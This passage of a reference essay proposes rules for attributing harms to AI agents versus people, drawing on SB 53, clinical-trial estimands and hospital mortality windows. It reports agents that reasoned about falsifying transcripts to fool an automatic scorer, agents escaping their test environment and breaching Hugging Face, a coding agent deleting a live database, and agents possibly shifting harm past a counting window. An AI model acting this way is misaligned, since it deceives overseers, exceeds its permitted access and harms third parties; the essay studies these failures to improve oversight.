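SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, is also a poor fit. Three of its four types of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. However, Wijk and colleagues found that agents that reasoned about falsifying their transcripts were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

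SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on what counts as one incident. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". If 40 agents working together each caused $30 million of damage, the $1.2 billion total would pass the threshold only if the damage were counted as one incident rather than 40.

The reporting deadlines all run forward from the day a company learns of the harm, so unlike an attribution window, they don't limit how old the cause can be. A 15-day deadline starting on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, would end on 4 August even if the cause dated from May. The 30-second rule for carmakers is an attribution window because it determines which crashes qualify, and a separate deadline applies to sending the report.

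### What a causal test can and can't count

A causal test can include the agents that stopped before the source code was stolen and exclude an agent that was running nearby but contributed nothing, whereas a long time window would include both. The causal test is therefore much better suited to agents that leave files, messages or running code behind.

SB 53 doesn't produce an incident rate, though. Like NHTSA's crash reporting, it defines which incidents count but doesn't require anyone to record runs, tasks or hours. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Because developers don't have to supply matching usage figures, a rise in the number of incidents could mean more dangerous models, more use, or better detection.

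The phrase "directly or indirectly" also sets no limit on how far back to trace causes. OpenAI's training, the shared software store and the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue all came before the attack. So did the design of ExploitGym, whose developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Someone has to decide which of these contributed enough to matter.

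A common way to test whether an action caused a harm is to check whether the harm would still have happened without it. This works badly when many agents can do the same job. Suppose five agents each find a different password, and any three passwords are enough to break into a system. Without any one agent, the other four passwords would still be enough, so by this test none of the five caused the break-in. If all five passwords were necessary, the test would count all five agents as causes, even though there is only one break-in in either case.

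The July incident had this kind of redundancy. The agent that set up the main message board didn't know that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also independently escaped the same layer of their test environment on 9 July. If either had been absent, the attack might have gone much the same way. It makes more sense to attribute the break-in to the group than to look for one decisive agent or step, which automated tools struggle to find even in a single failed task.

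*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) instead proposes looking for three kinds of factor. System factors concern how developers built and trained the agent, which in July included the training for persistence. Contextual factors concern what the agent encountered, which in July included the impossible tasks and the messages from other agents. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent understood or reasoned about the task, such as July's mistaken belief about the scorer. The categories help an investigator avoid stopping at the first explanation, but they don't show how much each factor contributed. Rerunning the evaluation without one of the factors would give better evidence of that, but the outside investigators had no access to the main model.

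Causal investigations are also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents using that model had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically but investigate only the most serious ones in depth. That seems reasonable, since counting incidents requires a record of every one but not a detailed study of each.

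### When a person could still have stopped it

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure between people and agents. It separates cases in which nobody could intervene in time from cases in which an intervention or hand-over failed. In one incident, a Replit coding agent deleted a business's live database, and the founder found out only afterwards. By then it was too late to take over from the agent, so a window based on hand-overs has nothing to measure.

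The July incident contains both kinds of failure. OpenAI's staff could have stopped an earlier evaluation on 27 June but did not. The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the chance to intervene depended on both what OpenAI was monitoring and how fast the agents worked.

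All 12 types of failure occurred both when people took part in each step and when agents worked largely alone. The two arrangements differed in how far the harm spread and whether anyone could undo it. This doesn't show that either arrangement is safer, because the databases record incidents but not successful uses.

Even the 695 is a rough count. One database has 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six incidents appear in both. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 more that qualified. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure types may be nearly complete.

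## Attribution rules for AI agents

A company that runs AI agents has records of the tasks that went well, which incident databases lack, so it could publish a comparison between agents and people. It would first have to decide which harms count against the agents. The nine rules below are this reference's proposal for making that decision, and no regulator has adopted them.

1. State the question that the rate answers.
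2. Assign exposure as it accrues, never by how the task ended.
3. Keep the window open after a hand-over, a user stop or a crash.
4. Set the carry-over period from data, at the point where risk after a hand-over returns to baseline.
5. Move events and exposure together.
6. Give the agent and the comparison group the same follow-up.
7. Publish several windows, and the number of reassigned events that would reverse the main result.
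8. Record involvement and cause separately.
9. Fix the window before seeing the data.

### Ten thousand tasks, four ratios

Suppose a company's agents work on 10,000 tasks and hand each one to a person when they finish or get stuck. Twenty harms occur while an agent is acting, and 15 more occur within an hour of the hand-over. Investigators trace another 10 harms, all within 30 days, to the agents' actions. People cause 5 more in later work on the same tasks. In a comparison group, people do 10,000 similar tasks from start to finish and cause 40 harms over the same 30 days.

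| Harms counted for the agents | Agents / people | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| While an agent is acting | 20 / 40 | 0.50 | 0.29–0.86 |
| Also the hour after the hand-over | 35 / 40 | 0.88 | 0.56–1.38 |
| Also later harms traced to the agents | 45 / 40 | 1.13 | 0.73–1.72 |
| Also harms in later human work | 50 / 40 | 1.25 | 0.82–1.89 |

The 1.25 figure suits a manager deciding whether to give such tasks to agents, because it includes everything that went wrong on those tasks. A developer who wants to know whether the agents' own actions do more harm than people's would use 1.13, which leaves out the 5 harms that people caused later. The 1.13 figure assumes that agents caused all 15 harms in the first hour, but nobody traced their causes.

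The 15 extra harms in the 0.88 ratio matter to a company planning how closely staff should watch a task just after taking it over. The 20 harms in the 0.50 ratio indicate how much harm someone monitoring the agents live might have interrupted. Neither ratio compares agents fairly with people, because the agents' count stops at the hand-over or an hour later, while the people's count runs for 30 days. If 24 of the people's 40 harms happened during the task, the ratio for harm during the task would be 20/24, or 0.83.

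For counts a and b from equal numbers of tasks, the approximate interval runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where:

k = exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Only the 0.50 ratio has an interval that excludes 1, and it is the least fair of the four comparisons. The other three are compatible with agents being either safer or more dangerous than people. Even if 50 and 40 harms per 10,000 tasks were the true rates, the company would need about 71,000 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The intervals also assume that the harms are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if several came from one faulty file that agents shared.

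### Treating a hand-over as an intercurrent event

Drug researchers face a similar choice about which question to answer when patients stop taking a drug. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials, addressed this choice in its guideline E9(R1), *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The guideline requires researchers to define an estimand, a precise description of the effect that a trial aims to estimate. An estimand specifies the treatments, the patients, the outcome and a summary such as a ratio of rates.

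Researchers also have to decide how to handle intercurrent events, which occur after treatment begins and change the meaning of later measurements or make them impossible. Examples include stopping the drug, adding another one or dying. A hand-over fits this definition because a later harm may result from the agent's work, the person's, or both.

ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. Stopping the drug is an intercurrent event, and researchers can still find out what happens next if the patient stays in the trial. If the patient leaves the trial, the later data are missing. Similarly, a company can still check for harm after a hand-over. A company that doesn't check has missing data and shouldn't count the task as harmless.

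The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each suits a different question about an agent.

| Strategy | What to do about a hand-over | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Count every harm on the task, whoever has control | What happens if we give these tasks to agents? |
| While on treatment | Stop counting at the hand-over | How much harm occurs while agents are acting? |
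| Composite | Count the hand-over itself as a failure | How often do agents finish without harm or help? |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what would have happened without it | What if nobody could take over? |
| Principal stratum | Study only tasks that the agent would not hand over | How safe are agents on tasks they can finish? |

The treatment policy strategy gives the figure of 1.25. Counting harms only while on treatment gives 20 harms and the figure of 0.50. Extending that window by an hour, much as the rofecoxib trial extended its window by 14 days, gives 0.88. Following every task for the full 30 days but counting only harm that the company attributes to the agents gives 1.13.

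A composite measure would need a count of how often people had to rescue a task. If people rescued 500 tasks, rescues would outnumber harms ten to one, and the measure would mostly reflect how often agents needed help. It would also penalise an agent that rightly asked for help. ICH allows researchers to define an intercurrent event by its reason, so a company could count only rescues after a mistake and leave out planned transfers.

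The hypothetical strategy requires simulations, or reruns in a closed test environment. Selecting the tasks that agents finished isn't enough to identify the principal stratum, because some of those tasks might have ended in a hand-over with a different user, and people might have stopped at different tasks. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, object that nobody can identify the members of a principal stratum in practice, so the result is of little direct use for decisions.

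Hernán and colleagues also object more broadly that the guideline starts with intercurrent events, although researchers can't tell whether an event is a departure from the treatment until they have described the treatment in full. If the plan is to take a drug unless it causes serious side effects, a patient who stops because of such side effects has followed the plan, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. They therefore prefer to specify the whole trial first, as in target trial emulation. They also argue that "while on treatment" only specifies which data to use and doesn't define an effect.

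This criticism is useful for assessing agents. Suppose a company lets an agent approve refunds up to $500 and requires it to pass larger ones to a person. Passing a $600 refund request to a person is then part of the system under study, and so is any harm from a confusing hand-over. Companies should describe the arrangement they plan to use before listing the ways a task might be interrupted. The five strategies are still useful for checking whether a published rate answers its readers' question.

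A similar distinction applies when people can choose whether to use an agent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates the effect of offering an AI system from the effect among those who use it, and describes reporting both as more informative. Suppose staff have access to agents for 10,000 tasks but use them on only half, and 50 harms occur instead of the 40 that would have occurred without access. Access added 10 harms per 10,000 tasks. If access had no effect on tasks done without agents, all 10 extra harms came from the 5,000 tasks done with them, so use added 20 harms per 10,000 tasks.

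### Questions and denominators

In the example, if the question isn't stated, the agents' rate could be anywhere from half the human rate to a quarter above it. Stating the question takes little work, though it limits a company's freedom to advertise its best figure. Readers may still repeat the number without the question, as Tesla did with NHTSA's 40% figure for Autosteer. Putting the question in the name of the measure would help, as in "harms within 30 days per 10,000 tasks given to agents".

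*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating exposure separately from harm, so that nobody mistakes wider use of a system for greater danger. An agent's exposure should start when it receives a task and stay on its record however the task ends. Classifying tasks by who finished them removes the hard cases from the agent's record. This made the customer-service agent seem to fail a seventh as often as people, even though it caused extra failures.

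The drawback is that someone must record who had control throughout, which is difficult when work is shared. If a developer edits one file while an agent changes another, any division of their time is arbitrary. To avoid dividing time, a company can count tasks instead of hours and assign each task to whoever received it first.

Counting harms per task also avoids penalising speed. Suppose agents take 10 minutes over a task that takes people two hours, and both groups cause 40 harms in 10,000 tasks. Per hour of work, the agents would look 12 times as dangerous as the people.

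If a company does calculate its harm rate per hour, it must add hours as well as harms when it widens the window. At 10 minutes a task, the agents in the example work for about 1,670 hours, and including the hour after each hand-over adds 10,000 more. Their 35 harms come to 21 per 1,000 hours if the company leaves out the added hours, but 3 per 1,000 if it includes them. Adding the hours made little difference for short windows in driving, but it can matter more for agents because their tasks can be much shorter than the window.

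However, moving exposure gives companies a new way to improve their figures. A company could claim a long carry-over period and fill the denominator with hours in which nothing was likely to go wrong. Rates per task don't have this weakness.

### After the hand-over

A hand-over, a user pressing stop and a software crash can all be early signs of the harm, so none of them should end the count. According to *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025), many drug trial analyses that researchers called intention-to-treat stopped following patients after an intercurrent event, although the method is supposed to include what happened next. A company could similarly publish a rate for "all tasks" even though its records end at the hand-over.

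Following tasks for longer is expensive, particularly when the work has moved to a customer's own systems. It also means counting harms that people caused on their own. Including these would be unfair if the rate were meant to assign blame, but a manager choosing between agents and people needs to know the total harm under each arrangement.

How long to keep counting depends on the carry-over period. A company can plot the rate of harm by time since the hand-over and find when it falls to the rate for similar work that people did alone. *30-day mortality or longer follow-up?* makes a comparable estimate for heart surgery in the Netherlands, where the patients' survival curve ran parallel to that of the general population from about day 120. For the rest of the first year, patients had 0.065 deaths per 1,000 person-days, compared with 0.06 among people of the same age. A 30-day limit would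 have ended the count about three months too early.

To find that point, a company must follow tasks for longer than the window it chooses, and it needs enough harms to draw the curve. The method can also miss a small risk that lasts a long time. In the example, 15 harms occur in the first hour after the hand-over and 15 in the rest of the 30 days, so the hourly rate falls by a factor of about 700. The risk would appear to return to normal after an hour, yet investigators traced 10 of the later harms to the agents. If an agent leaves code, messages or credentials behind, the company should treat its estimate of the carry-over period as a minimum and keep tracing later harms.

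### The same follow-up and the same scrutiny

ICH warns researchers not to mistake a difference in how long they observed two groups for an effect of treatment. The 0.50 figure reflects this error. Observing both groups for the same length of time delays the results, however, and after a 30-day wait a company may publish figures for an agent it has already replaced.

Investigators may find a larger share of one group's harms than another's, even when they observe both groups for the same amount of time. Suppose agents and people each cause 40 harms. Investigators find 90% of the agents' harms, because the logs record every step, but only 60% of the people's. The ratio of agent harms to human harms found would be 36/24, or 1.5, although neither group is more dangerous. One remedy is for reviewers to check a random sample of finished tasks from both groups without knowing who did each one.

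The tasks must also be alike, and random assignment is the most reliable way to make them so. If managers choose which tasks go to agents, the company has to adjust for the differences it can measure, and some differences will probably remain.

### Reporting the result

A company should choose one main figure and publish the results for other exposure windows beside it. Marketing staff and critics can then each pick the number they like, but publishing only one figure would be worse, because readers couldn't tell how much it depended on the window.

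A sensitivity analysis, as ICH defines it, keeps the question fixed and varies the assumptions behind the answer. A table of windows is not one, because switching from the window that gives 0.50 to the one that gives 1.25 changes the question. ICH also mentions tipping-point analysis, which finds how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes. The number of events that would reverse a result serves the same purpose. Only 5 more harms on the agents' side would raise the 0.88 to 1, and the agents' tasks had 15 harms after the first hour.

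Companies should record whether an agent was involved in a harm separately from whether it caused the harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for 487 publicly disclosed events, of which 184 involved actual harm. An AI system acted in 124 of the 184, a person acted on its output in 31, and the system was itself the target in 29. Counting only the systems' own actions would leave out about a third of the harmful events, but counting all 184 as agent failures would blame agents for attacks on them.

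Kumar and colleagues marked these roles as debatable in 113 records. Of the events in which an AI system acted, 33% involved actual harm, but reassigning the debatable records could move that share anywhere from 27% to 42%. This range doesn't measure how often agents fail, because the registry has no count of agents in use and more than half of its records are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed security flaws.

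Establishing cause takes much longer than checking a log, and the company that does it has an interest in the answer, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage. The main count should therefore include every harm that occurs during the assigned tasks. The company can publish its judgements of cause beside that count, with the name of whoever made them and the number of disputed cases.

A company that fixes the window in advance can't try several and choose the most flattering, or use a different window for each study, as Merck did in its report on the Alzheimer's trials. ICH warns that changing the estimand during a trial can make the result less credible, and says researchers who do this should normally amend the protocol.

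A company can follow this rule and still set the carry-over period from data if it estimates the period from one quarter's tasks and applies it to the next quarter's. But agents change quickly, so last quarter's estimate may be too short for a new model that leaves scheduled jobs running. If so, the company should still publish the figure calculated with the planned period, add one calculated with a longer period, and use the longer period from then on.

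### What to log

These rules are impossible to apply if the records show only whether an agent was running when the harm occurred. They require the fields below for people's tasks as well as agents'.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Task identifier and type, who received the task first, and how the company chose them | Keeps each task in the group where it began |
| Start and end of each period of control by an agent, a person or both | Measures exposure |
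| Time of each hand-over, stop or crash, who started it and why | Allows any window, and separates planned transfers from rescues |
| Model version, session identifier and links to other agents' sessions | Connects a harm to earlier work by other agents |
| Actions taken, and the state of files, accounts and tools before and after | Shows what the agent left behind |
| When the harm began, when someone noticed it, and how severe it was | Places the harm in time, however late anyone finds it |
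| Who was involved, the judged cause, who judged it and how confident they were | Separates fact from judgement |
| Date of the last check for harm | Shows whether both groups had the same follow-up |

Ezell and colleagues recommend several of these fields, including timestamps, session identifiers, exact versions and the state of each tool before, during and after use. They also want developers to keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. Because such records can contain private messages and account details, they accept a limited retention period and cite Anthropic's default at the time, 30 days.

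Keeping logs for only 30 days is too short for these rules. In the earlier refund example, customers got the wrong amounts six weeks after a coding agent changed the calculation, so a 30-day log would have been deleted about two weeks before anyone had a reason to read it. Even if the follow-up period is only 30 days, logs need to last longer because investigators need time to trace harms that appear on the last day. One compromise is to delete message contents early but keep times, versions and identifiers for much longer. Investigators could then still count harms and measure exposure, but often couldn't establish the cause.

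Companies have to set up these records before they deploy an agent because, as Lin and colleagues note, they may be unable to recover the information later. The company that runs an agent usually has the best data but also a stake in the result. Lin and colleagues suggest outside audits and controlled access to the data, so that others can check the conclusions without the company having to publish its logs.

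### Harm just outside the limit

Any published limit gives a company a reason to delay harm until after it. With a one-hour window, an agent could hand over earlier, or leave a risky step in a script that runs two hours later. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training an agent to avoid only harms that appear within an hour does not penalize harms that appear after two.

Deaths after surgery are one way to test whether people respond to limits like this. US hospitals are judged partly on how many patients die within 30 days of an operation. A hospital could improve its figure by keeping dying patients on life support until day 31. If hospitals do this, deaths should jump just after day 30.

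Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) looked for such changes in 595,089 US admissions for major heart surgery between 2005 and 2009. The risk of death rose abruptly at about day 30, with no clear medical explanation. They suggest the 30-day measure may have influenced doctors, but say further studies would have to establish this. The confidence interval for the timing runs from day 20 to day 35, so the rise may have begun well before day 30, which gaming would not explain.

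Later studies found no such effect. *Using a National Representative Sample* (Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues, 2019) cites research by Hua and others that found no increase in deaths immediately after day 30 among bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York. The 2019 study itself covered about 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 hospitals and found no significant increase in deaths at any hospital from days 26–30 to days 31–35.

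The test Qiu and colleagues ran on each hospital was probably too weak to detect gaming. Because they tested so many hospitals, they required a p-value of 0.00029 or less. If each test compared five daily death rates with five others, as their description suggests, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.008, so no hospital could have reached significance, however blatant the gaming. Their survival curve for all the hospitals together is better evidence. It has no visible drop at day 30, though gaming at a few hospitals or in one specialty might not show up in it.

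In *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*, Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the limit for counting deaths after bypass surgery in New York State from 30 days to 90. If some hospitals had been delaying many deaths until after day 30, the longer limit should have made them look worse than the others, but the assessment of hospitals did not change.

More direct evidence comes from Newark Beth Israel Medical Center. US regulators judged transplant programmes partly by the share of patients still alive a year after surgery. ProPublica obtained an April 2019 recording in which the hospital's director of heart and lung transplants said of a patient in a vegetative state, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum." June 30 was the date of the next survival report. In another recording, a surgeon recalled a lung transplant patient who stayed in the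 hospital until day 366, left for rehabilitation and died that day.

The hospital said that excerpts taken out of context could distort such discussions. Regulators later investigated. According to a second ProPublica article, they found no evidence that the hospital had told the family of a patient matching the first man's details that his prognosis was poor. Most of their findings concerned the hospital's failure to correct repeated surgical problems, and the hospital disputed some of the findings.

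Hospitals can also improve their mortality figures by changing which patients they treat or how they classify deaths. Qiu and colleagues describe surgeons in New York turning away high-risk patients after the state published their results, and a sharp rise in the share of British deaths that hospitals recorded under palliative care. A company could similarly improve an AI agent's figures by refusing difficult tasks or classifying them as outside the agent's intended use. A longer window would not correct either practice, but a record of every task and how it was assigned would help expose both.

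These studies do not show that hospitals commonly delay deaths past day 30. They provide stronger evidence that the 30-day limit misses harm even when nobody manipulates it. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* found that, in Japanese cancer surgery, the limit captured only 39% to 53% of surgery-related deaths, depending on the operation. Capturing at least 90% took 120 to 150 days. *Beyond 30-day mortality* reported that 57 patients died within six months of stomach cancer surgery, only 5 of them in the first 30 days. Some of the later deaths may have been unrelated to the operation.

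Companies should therefore publish how many harms occurred just before and just after the limit, though a small company couldn't detect gaming this way. Suppose agents cause 10 late harms per 10,000 tasks, spread evenly over 30 days. A company would need about 150,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of harms in the five days after the limit.

An audit of a random sample with a longer follow-up would work for smaller companies too. The auditor could set the length of the follow-up in advance but not tell the company until the tasks were finished. The company would then not know which date to aim for, and the auditor could not choose a date to suit the result.
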